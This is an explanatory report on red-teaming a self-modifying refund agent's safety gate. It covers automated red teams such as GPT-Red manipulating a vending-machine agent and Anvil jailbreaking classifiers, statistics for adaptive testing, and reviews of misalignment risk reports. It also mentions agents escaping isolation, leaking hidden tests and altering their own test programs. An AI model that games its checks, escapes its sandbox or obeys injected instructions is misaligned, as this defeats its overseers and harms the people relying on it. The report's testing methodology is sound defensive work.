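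Le and colleagues propose a defence that is itself self-modifying. After each harmful failure, it writes a rule into its memory and consults that rule in later tasks. An attack that works today may therefore fail tomorrow, as intended, but two attackers who arrive a day apart face different defences. If Tern built a gate like this, the testers would have to record the gate's memory at every attempt. They would also have to try to make it store a bad rule, since it would be learning from material that attackers wrote.

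### GPT-Red and Anvil

Human attackers outperformed automated ones in the study by Nasr and colleagues. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an automated red team that had outperformed people, at least on the tests the companies chose.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT‑Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did.

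To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI rebuilt a set of prompt-injection challenges from earlier research. GPT-Red and the humans separately attacked an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, which makes it less likely that GPT-Red had merely memorised what worked. However, OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, and either could account for part of the difference.

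GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used, and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is closer to Tern's situation than a chatbot test, since the harm comes from actions involving money. It also suggests that a team that can practise on a good replica may need very few attempts on the live system, so a low limit on live attempts protects Tern less than it seems to.

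OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI measured this in scenarios kept out of training, but the attacks still came from GPT-Red, the attacker the model had trained against. The result is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker that uses different methods.

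Anthropic's system is called Anvil. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The method had to work on classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, in this case about chemical and biological weapons.

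In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. It tested the automated system on eight questions from bounties held between April and September, using three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives more detail from a technical post that Anthropic published in November. Anvil runs many separate copies of Claude, and each copy adjusts its requests based on the target's replies. In a test of classifiers that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning, Anvil found its first serious leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

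Anthropic also had Claude sort samples of the attacks into 54 strategies. Anvil and the human team both found 30 of them, Anvil alone found six, and the humans alone found 18. The strategies only humans found had lower average severity scores, with a median of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil found. Anvil won 23 of 24 comparisons, but an owner who dismissed the human team for that reason would still lose a third of the known strategies.

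In both cases the developer chose the targets, the human baseline and the definition of success, ran the comparison and decided what to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing its test eight months before the result. But the test was whether the automated findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. Anthropic says it hopes to stay ahead of state-backed attackers, but beating bounty hunters doesn't show that it can. Anthropic writes in its current roadmap that it cannot assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

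Tern can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. It could build an attacker from a commercial model, but that model's safeguards may interfere. According to 智东西, when Anthropic left the safeguards on for the model that powers Anvil, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. If this happened to Tern without anyone noticing, every campaign would fail because of the attacker's safeguards, and the gate would appear very effective.

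Asking Tern's agent to attack its own gate has a related problem, because the agent may write weaker attacks than a separate session would. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits an adaptive attacker's work into explaining why the last attempt failed and writing the next one. When separate sessions of the same model did both jobs, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. When the attacked agent explained its own behaviour and a separate session wrote the next attack, the rate rose to 63.2%. When the attacked agent did both, it fell to 46.2%.

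Refusals explain much of that fall, since the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. But in one set-up the agent refused only 3.6% of the time and still wrote much less effective attacks, so refusals don't explain all of it. Tern should therefore use a separate attacker and look at the quality of its attempts as well as the number of refusals. The study also shows that a good explanation of a refusal helps an attacker. Detailed reasons from a gate help an honest agent write better changes, but a dishonest agent can also use them to get past the gate, so the testers should receive exactly the explanations that the agent would.

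### Designing a test for attackers who adapt

An adaptive test starts with attackers who know as much about the gate as the claim's level of access allows. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. They also advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, because designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. Tern's engineers could do this for a few days before the outside team arrives, so that the team doesn't spend its budget on faults the engineers could have found.

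The testers should then report, for each number of attempts, the share of campaigns that had succeeded by that point. The next table shows invented results for two of Tern's gates, with 20 campaigns against each.

| Attempts made in each campaign | Campaigns that had broken gate 3.1 | Campaigns that had broken gate 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 200 | 14 | 7 |

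After ten attempts the gates look about equally good. After 100, half of the campaigns have broken gate 3.1 but only three have broken gate 3.2, so the repair evidently made attacks harder. But the number of campaigns that have broken gate 3.2 more than doubles between 100 and 200 attempts, and Tern has no reason to think that it would level off soon after. If a campaign ends early, for instance because a tester falls ill after 60 attempts, Tern should count it only up to that point, not as a failure to break the gate in 200 attempts.

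Anthropic's tests of the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning show that a fixed attack set can make a defence look stronger than it is against attackers who adapt. 智东西 reports that, across successive versions of the classifiers, the share of fixed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil adapted its attacks, the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions had produced a serious leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. An attacker who adapts can therefore still get through with about three times as many requests as before.

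The third measure, the success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic, fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic had improved other protections in the same period and doesn't attribute the whole fall to this work. Real attackers may also have given up sooner than Anvil did.

A threefold increase in effort may deter a customer who wants a larger refund, but it would do little to deter someone with an automated attacker and a budget. The effort needed also depends on the attacker. Human experts needed 235 times as many requests as Anvil to find a first leak, and Anvil succeeds more often when a stronger model powers it. So a statement like "breaking this gate takes 100 attempts" should name the attacker and the date.

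*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports the testing effort alongside the result, so readers can see how hard the testers tried. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That claim would still be true even if an attack had gotten such answers to seven of the eight.

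Tern should keep some families of attack secret from the people who build and repair the gate. The referee could sort the attacks by their underlying idea, give the developers seven of ten families, and use the other three only in the final test. Splitting the attacks at random would not work, because variants of the same idea would end up in both sets.

An experiment by Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, shows how a defence can fit its development tests too closely. They had an AI agent retrain a small model whose safety training someone had removed. The agent could test its versions any number of times on 338 questions, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen a final version. The rules allowed refusals of harmless requests to rise by at most five percentage points. On the hidden questions, the final version gave almost no harmful help, but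 its refusals of harmless requests rose by seven points, over the limit. Both sets of questions came from the same two collections, so new kinds of question might have revealed a larger gap. Skye and Eam therefore recommend testing with unseen families of scenarios. Once developers learn how their defence did on a family, that family is no longer secret, so the referee needs new ones for each round.

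After a repair, the old team should repeat its successful attack to check that the hole is closed. Then a fresh team should attack the repaired gate from scratch, because the old team will tend to search near where it last succeeded. Outsiders can bring different methods and keep finding faults for a long time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government red-teamers in the United States and Britain found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment.

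The cycle of attack and repair also needs a stopping rule, or luck will end it. Suppose that Tern's repairs achieve nothing and every fresh team has a 60% chance of breaking the gate. If Tern hires up to five teams and stops as soon as one fails, the chance that it gets a clean result is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

Tern would then announce that gate 3.5 had withstood a professional red team, a true but nearly worthless claim. A better rule sets the number of campaigns for each round, forbids ending a round early because the attackers seem stuck, and requires Tern to publish every round, including those in which the attackers broke the gate. It should also limit the number of repairs. If three teams in a row break the gate in three different ways, Tern probably needs to redesign it rather than patch it again.

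### Why keep a fixed set at all

Someone could object that adaptive testing sets a standard that nobody can meet. However many attackers fail, another might succeed, and Nasr and colleagues themselves write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On this view, the owner might as well use a fixed attack set, which takes less work.

The first part of this objection is correct, and it is a good reason to state claims narrowly. But Tern's claim is about a particular adversary with a stated budget, and a test with attackers of that kind is still much better evidence for the claim than a list of old attacks.

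Fixed attack sets remain useful as regression tests, particularly when the system rewrites itself. Tern's agent could delete an awkward-looking instruction that somebody had added to stop last year's attack, and replaying that attack would show within minutes that it worked again. Using the same attacks on every version also makes the versions easier to compare than adaptive campaigns do, since no two of those campaigns are the same.

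A library of past successful attacks can also speed up adaptive tests. Anthropic built one with 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation took about three hours instead of a day and still ranked the classifier versions in the same order.

An adaptive attacker can also be the wrong test. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that fixed evaluations miss rare failures, while programs that optimise an attack often produce text that real users are unlikely to write. If Tern is mainly worried about accidents, it will learn more from a large sample of ordinary complaints than from the cleverest attack on its gate.

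### Guarantees that don't depend on guessing the attack

Cryptographers, by contrast, define security over all attackers who satisfy certain assumptions, such as a limit on computing power, as Nasr and colleagues explain. Nobody has to list the attacks, because the argument also covers those that no one has thought of.

A similar argument applies to parts of a change-management system. If the agent's account has no permission to write to the gate's files, the operating system will block every attempt, no matter how an attacker words the request or how often the agent tries. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave the gate alone offers no such assurance, because an attacker can try to persuade the agent to disobey it. This is the main reason to enforce a protected core through permissions.

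The same idea exists for prompt injection. He et al. mention CaMeL, a system that plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any outside material, so that the material cannot redirect the plan. They left such systems out of their comparison because a fair test needs tasks in which the agent must rely on outside material to do its work.

Le and colleagues tested a related design, DRIFT, which restricts the agent's tools and keeps outside material away from its decisions about what to do next. On one benchmark, it cut the success rate of fixed prompt injections from 49.0% to 3.7%. On another, it cut the rate from 33.0% to 2.1%, but the agent also went from completing 73.3% of ordinary tasks to 28.3%. DRIFT did little against adaptive jailbreaks. One attack program's success rate fell from 98.0% to 79.7%, and the other's stayed at about 50%. In a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from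 the user, and DRIFT lets the agent follow the user's instructions.

Similarly, a protected core keeps a gate's rules intact but doesn't make them good. If gate 3.1 has no rule against a certain kind of harmful change, the permissions will preserve that omission. Roesner and Kohno's attack, for example, worked without touching the agent's files.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that testers can attack. Somebody has to set the permissions correctly, and a misconfiguration caused the three incidents at Anthropic. The software that enforces the permissions must have no unknown flaws like the ones that let OpenAI's agents escape. The list of protected things has to be complete, and it was incomplete when Hyperagents leaked its hidden tests.

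Companies have begun to test these assumptions directly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic as saying that it now has unreleased models try to escape the software that isolates them, so it can find and fix weaknesses.

Tern can divide its budget accordingly. A short program can try to write to every protected file from the agent's account, and Tern can rerun it after each update at almost no cost. An operating systems specialist can spend a few days testing the isolation. Permissions don't settle whether the gate recognises a harmful change that the agent submits in the ordinary way, so Tern can use the 30 campaigns to test that.

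## Judging a reported result and deciding when to test again

Most people who rely on a red-team exercise had no part in it and have to judge its result from a report or one sentence in a press release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that a red-team result indicates how a system might fail, but that people often treat it as a guarantee. A company that announces it will red-team a model for safety is promising a measurement, but many readers take this to mean that the model will be safe afterwards. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but the owner then has to fix it.

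### Nine questions about a report

The order matters, because the number of trials means little until the reader knows what the testers attacked and why.

1. Which version did the testers attack? The answer should cover the gate, the model underneath the agent and the agent's own starting version. "Tern's refund agent" may be a different program a week later.
2. Which claim did they test? A reader should be able to name a result that would have proved it false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't generally make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.
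3. Which adversary did they imitate? A gate that stops every customer may be helpless against an employee. CSET adds that testers may lack the expertise the exercise needs, or may not resemble the attackers they stand in for.
4. In which setting did they work? According to CSET, most exercises examine a model by itself, although many of the harms that worry people depend on the services around it. For a gate, the reader needs to know whether human approvers took part and how busy they were.
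5. How many independent trials did they complete? Thirty campaigns of 20 attempts are 30 trials.
6. What was the positive control? CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. An agent with no gate at all would show how much the gate adds. A copy with one rule missing is harder to break, so it reveals more about the testers' skill.
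7. What did the owner leave out? Common omissions are earlier rounds that the attackers won, campaigns that ended early, and passages removed before publication.
8. Who chose the attacks? The gate's developers will tend to choose dangers for which they have already written rules.
9. Who paid the testers, and who could change their text? The owner usually pays because nobody else has a reason to, so payment alone doesn't discredit a report. It matters more whether the fee depended on the result and whether the owner could stop publication.

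### Kaur's reporting template

Developers often omit the numbers needed to answer the fifth question. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result came with the exact numbers of harmful cases and cases tested. None of the documents explained how far the trials depended on one another.

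The exact result appears to be in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses separately. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and four of them produced a response that its scoring method judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users. The documents predate the models of 2026, and developers may report more now.

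Kaur's remedy is a template with 22 fields, which a developer completes for each kind of harm and each model. The next table fills in the main fields for a fictional test. Tern has redesigned its gate, and in April 2027 ten new testers each run three campaigns against the new version, gate 4.0, and all 30 fail.

| Field | Entry for gate 4.0 | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A refund above €50 without staff approval, caused by a customer who controls the parcel-tracking data | It fixes what counts as a success |
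| Procedure | Adaptive campaigns of up to 20 attempts | A fixed list of attacks would support a weaker claim |
| Trial unit | One campaign | It stops Tern from presenting 600 attempts as 600 trials |
| Trials and successes | 30 and 0 | Both numbers must use the same unit |
| Correlation between campaigns by one tester | 0.1, estimated from tests of gate 3.1 in which some campaigns succeeded | Three campaigns by one person provide less evidence than three by different people |
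| Effective number of trials | 25 | It shows roughly how much the correlation costs |
| 95% upper bound on the campaign success rate | 9.5%, or 10.5% allowing for the correlation | Higher rates fit the result poorly |
| Success against weak gates | 9 of 10 copies with one rule deleted, so at least 61% with 95% confidence | A team that never breaks anything proves nothing by failing |
| Success against sound gates | Assumed to be at most 10% | The evidence depends on the gap between this rate and the one above |
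| Evidence required | The odds that the gate is weak must fall to a fifth | Tern sets the standard before it sees the result |
| Attack families the developers had not seen | 0 successes in 9 campaigns, an upper bound of 28% | The gate may be fitted to familiar attacks |
| Beyond the test's reach | Flaws that far fewer than one campaign in ten would find | More campaigns of this kind would not settle the matter at a reasonable price |

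The "evidence required" entry comes from Kaur's rule for setting a standard. Tern considers releasing a weak gate 20 times as bad as a needless delay, and before the test it put the odds that gate 4.0 was weak at 1 to 4. A clean result therefore has to divide those odds by at least five, bringing them to 1 to 20 or lower.

Whether it does depends on what Tern means by "weak". If a weak gate has a whole rule missing, these testers would break it at least 61% of the time, and two failed campaigns are enough. It is much harder to tell a gate that 10% of campaigns would break from one that 5% would break. The 30 failed campaigns divide the odds that the gate is the weaker of these two by 5.1 if the campaigns are independent, but only by 4.3 after allowing for the correlation, so Tern has narrowly missed its own standard. It could have hired two more testers if it had done this calculation in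 advance.

Tern could still publish these three sentences:

- "In April 2027, ten testers who had the gate's code ran 30 campaigns against gate 4.0, and none produced a refund above €50 without approval."
- "With 95% confidence, fewer than 11% of campaigns like these would succeed."
- "The same testers broke into nine of ten copies from which the referee had deleted one rule, so they would probably have found a gap of that kind."

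The test would not justify these three:

- "Attackers cannot get an unapproved refund out of Tern's agent." Thirty failures are almost no evidence that success is impossible.
- "Gate 4.0 stopped 600 out of 600 attacks, so fewer than one attack in 200 gets through." The test consisted of 30 trials, not 600.
- "Gate 4.0 will protect our customers throughout 2027." Tern's agent will change during the year, and so will the attackers.

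### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion but reject its reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that argument in October.

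Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

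This was a review of a written argument, not a red-team exercise, but readers of red-team reports face the same difficulty. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably credit the safeguards. Similarly, all 30 campaigns against gate 4.0 might have failed because Tern's agent was too clumsy to write a working refund tool. The gate would then look effective, but the protection would disappear with the next model.

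In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company based this partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A red team makes the same mistake if it counts a crashed campaign as one that the gate defeated.

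With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because its own evaluations had since indicated that the model couldn't do such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR published both its original review and an update that accounts for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can compare them.

Two publications from November show how to handle evidence that a company wants to keep secret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found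 most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know that evidence is missing, though they can't check the conclusions against it.

### How independent the reviewers are

The terms of these reviews differ, and they are worth checking in any report. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

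Newer terms give METR more freedom. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also provides them with computers and workspace, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

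Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Those terms answer part of the criticism, because Anthropic gave up its veto and can't suppress an unwelcome analysis, but METR still depends on the company for access. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, which is evidence against the suspicion that friendship has made it lenient, though nobody knows what a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic would have written. Such a reviewer, without access, would also have had to judge Anthropic's monitoring from the public version, which made the monitoring look stronger.

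Tern faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A security firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Tern can reduce this pressure by paying the whole fee in advance and letting the referee choose the next firm. The testers' report should also disclose any personal ties and state whether Tern had the right to edit or block it.

### When a result expires

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. CSET calls a red-team result a snapshot and expects results to differ after changes to the model, its safeguards or the red team. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concludes that, for misalignment risks, assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing a single model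 when it is publicly released.

The problem is worse for a self-modifying system. If every accepted change invalidated earlier results, a test of Tern's agent could be out of date the same afternoon. Tern therefore needs to define in advance which later versions a result covers. Anthropic tried something similar in a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's review (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

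Tern might say that the April result covers any version of the agent that has the same model, permissions and update procedure as the tested versions, and that differs from them only through changes accepted by gate 4.0. The changes in the next table fall outside that scope, so they require a new test.

| What changed | Why the old result may no longer hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| The gate, including its thresholds and human approvers | The testers attacked a different gate | A full exercise with new weakened copies |
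| The evaluator, including scorers and hidden tests | The same proposal may get a different verdict | A comparison of old and new scores, then a full exercise |
| The base model | The agent may find leaks or write tools that were beyond the old model | A full exercise |
| The procedure that writes the agent's changes | The agent may propose kinds of change that nobody tested | A full exercise |
| Permissions | An accepted change can do more damage | Ten campaigns aimed at the new permission, or a full exercise if it involves more money |
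| Tools that add a power or a source of outside data | The tool may offer a way around the gate | Ten campaigns aimed at the tool |
| The way memory is stored, imported or summarised | Notes may lose the conditions that made them safe | Ten campaigns that start from a long-used memory |

The row on the update procedure is based on a warning by Gong and colleagues that safety tests designed for one updater may not cover what its successor produces. They also recommend rescoring the same candidates when an evaluator changes. If the old scorer gave a harmful change 0.4 and the new one gives it 0.8, the difference comes from the scorer, because both scored the same change.

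Tern may not need new attackers after other changes, such as a faster server, a redesigned page in the customer app, the removal of a permission, or an ordinary note that the gate has accepted. It should still run its automatic tests, because a faster server can affect a gate that relies on a time limit, and the agent may respond to a lost permission by looking for another route.

The result also needs an expiry date, because attackers improve even if Tern changes nothing. Six months is a reasonable guess, but no study cited here measures how quickly red-team results go out of date. The date should move earlier if the gate's code leaks or a much stronger attacking model is released.

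### Harmless changes that do damage together

Suppose gate 4.0 accepts a note telling Tern's agent to treat a message in the staff section of a complaint as approval. Only staff can write there, so the note is safe. A month later, the gate accepts a tool that copies long customer messages into the staff section, where approvers can read them more easily. The tool is also safe by itself, and neither change looks like an attack, but together they let a customer approve a refund by sending a long message.

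Testing every combination of rules soon becomes impractical. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, and a problem may appear only when three rules are combined. Testing the whole set at once is more practical.

The Self-Healing Harness includes a test of this kind, which Tayebati and colleagues call a regression guard. It reruns all stored cases and reports a failure if any case loses 0.05 or more on any measure. But the guard could not have caught the decline in the run described earlier, which used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark about using applications. As the agent's rules grew to 70, its lead over the same agent without the harness shrank from each quarter of the run to the next and ended as a deficit of 0.016.

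Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why the guard missed the decline. It replays only sessions in which something went wrong, but the decline was spread over all the tasks. Its limit of 0.05 applies to single cases, while the final deficit was an average and much smaller. A replay may also not recreate live use, in which the agent has to search a crowded collection of rules.

They suggest that the rules may have given conflicting advice or that the growing collection may have distracted the model from its task, but their data can't separate these causes. The amount of text the model processed per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without the harness.

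The evidence for accumulated harm is only suggestive. Of the five configurations with quarter-by-quarter figures, three showed an upward trend. On the same benchmark with another model, the agent kept its lead in every quarter while its rules grew from 10 to 47. A trend as clear as the decline with Luna would arise by chance in about 2% of single runs, but the chance of at least one such trend in five runs is about 10%.

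Small losses can also add up because of how a gate makes its comparisons. Since the Infinity Machine's gate allows a loss of 0.03 against the current version each time, ten accepted changes could lower the score by 0.30. To prevent this, an owner can keep one old version as a fixed reference. If rₜ is the measured risk of version t, the changes in risk from one version to the next add up to the difference between the last version and the first:

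(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀.

Tern can measure the right-hand side directly by testing the current and reference versions side by side. Gong and colleagues specify that such comparisons need the same evaluator and environment throughout, since otherwise a change in the test could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

The comparison has to be fairly large to reveal a slow decline. In the biggest experiment by Tayebati and colleagues, with 166 tasks and up to four trials of each, the difference between the two agents was 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Even there, a deficit of 0.016 would have been hard to distinguish from zero. Tern should therefore use a few hundred ordinary complaints for this comparison, because a handful of stored cases is unlikely to reveal the problem.

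### A plan for repeated tests

Tern's plan has three parts. A regression suite replays every attack that has succeeded and a selection of published ones. A monthly check compares the current agent with the reference version. A fresh team invents new attacks whenever a change listed in the earlier table occurs or the result expires.

The regression suite needs new cases over time because an agent can develop a fault that the old ones don't cover. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to alter the program that tests it. Such an agent would pass all the old tests that check whether it bypasses a permission check. When the fresh team finds a new attack, Tern adds it to the suite and tries it on saved versions of the agent, because the weakness may be much older than the test that revealed it. Blaming the most recent update could lead Tern to roll back the wrong change.

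How much new testing is needed depends on what changed. After Tern adds a tool that reads photographs of damaged parcels, ten campaigns aimed at that tool may be enough. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the success rate would be 26%. That is too weak to support a claim about the whole gate, but the campaigns would still be a useful search for obvious weaknesses. A new base model affects everything the agent writes, so the testers start again with the full number of campaigns and a new positive control. They need the control because they may be better or worse at attacking the new system than the April team was at attacking the old one.

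An owner could reasonably object that this costs too much, since even automatic checks are expensive. With the Self-Healing Harness, total spending was 1.72 times that of the plain agent, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. If each test costs $5.50, as testing one change did in the graded case from the Infinity Machine, replaying 200 old attacks costs $1,100, or about $400,000 a year if done every night. It would be clearly impractical to hire a €40,000 team for each of the six versions that a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine produces in a day.

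Tern can save most of this money by rotating the suite. Running twenty attacks a night costs about $40,000 a year and covers all 200 in ten nights, so if an old attack starts working again and works reliably, the testers will find it within ten days. Tern can also group large changes, for instance by installing a new model and two new tools in the same week, so that one exercise covers all three, but if an attack succeeds, the testers will have to find out which of the three made it possible.

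A stable protected core saves more retesting, because some findings don't depend on what the agent has written for itself. Suppose the April testers showed that the agent's account has no permission to write to the gate's files. Rewriting the agent's prompt doesn't change that permission, so the finding carries over to later versions. The same applies to the finding that the agent can't delete log entries.

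These findings carry over only while the boundary around the core stays where it was. A short program can check it after every accepted change:

- The files in the core match the tested copies exactly.
- The agent's account still fails when it tries to write to each of them.
- The agent can't read the hidden tests, including any copies in backups or version histories.
- The list of routes by which a change can become permanent has not grown.

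The last check is the easiest to forget. A new tool that saves scripts could let the agent make lasting changes without submitting them to the gate. The core files would all be identical, but the gate would no longer control everything it controlled in April. If any of the four checks fails, Tern should stop accepting changes and treat the old findings as expired until somebody explains the difference.

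Findings about the gate's judgement carry over less well. The thirty failed campaigns tested gate 4.0 only on changes that those testers and that agent could devise. A more capable agent may write a harmful change that resembles nothing in the test. If the new model is more capable, Tern has to pay for new attackers or keep the old model until it can. It could also run the new model with a refund limit of €10 instead of €50 during the test, so that a mistake would cost less.
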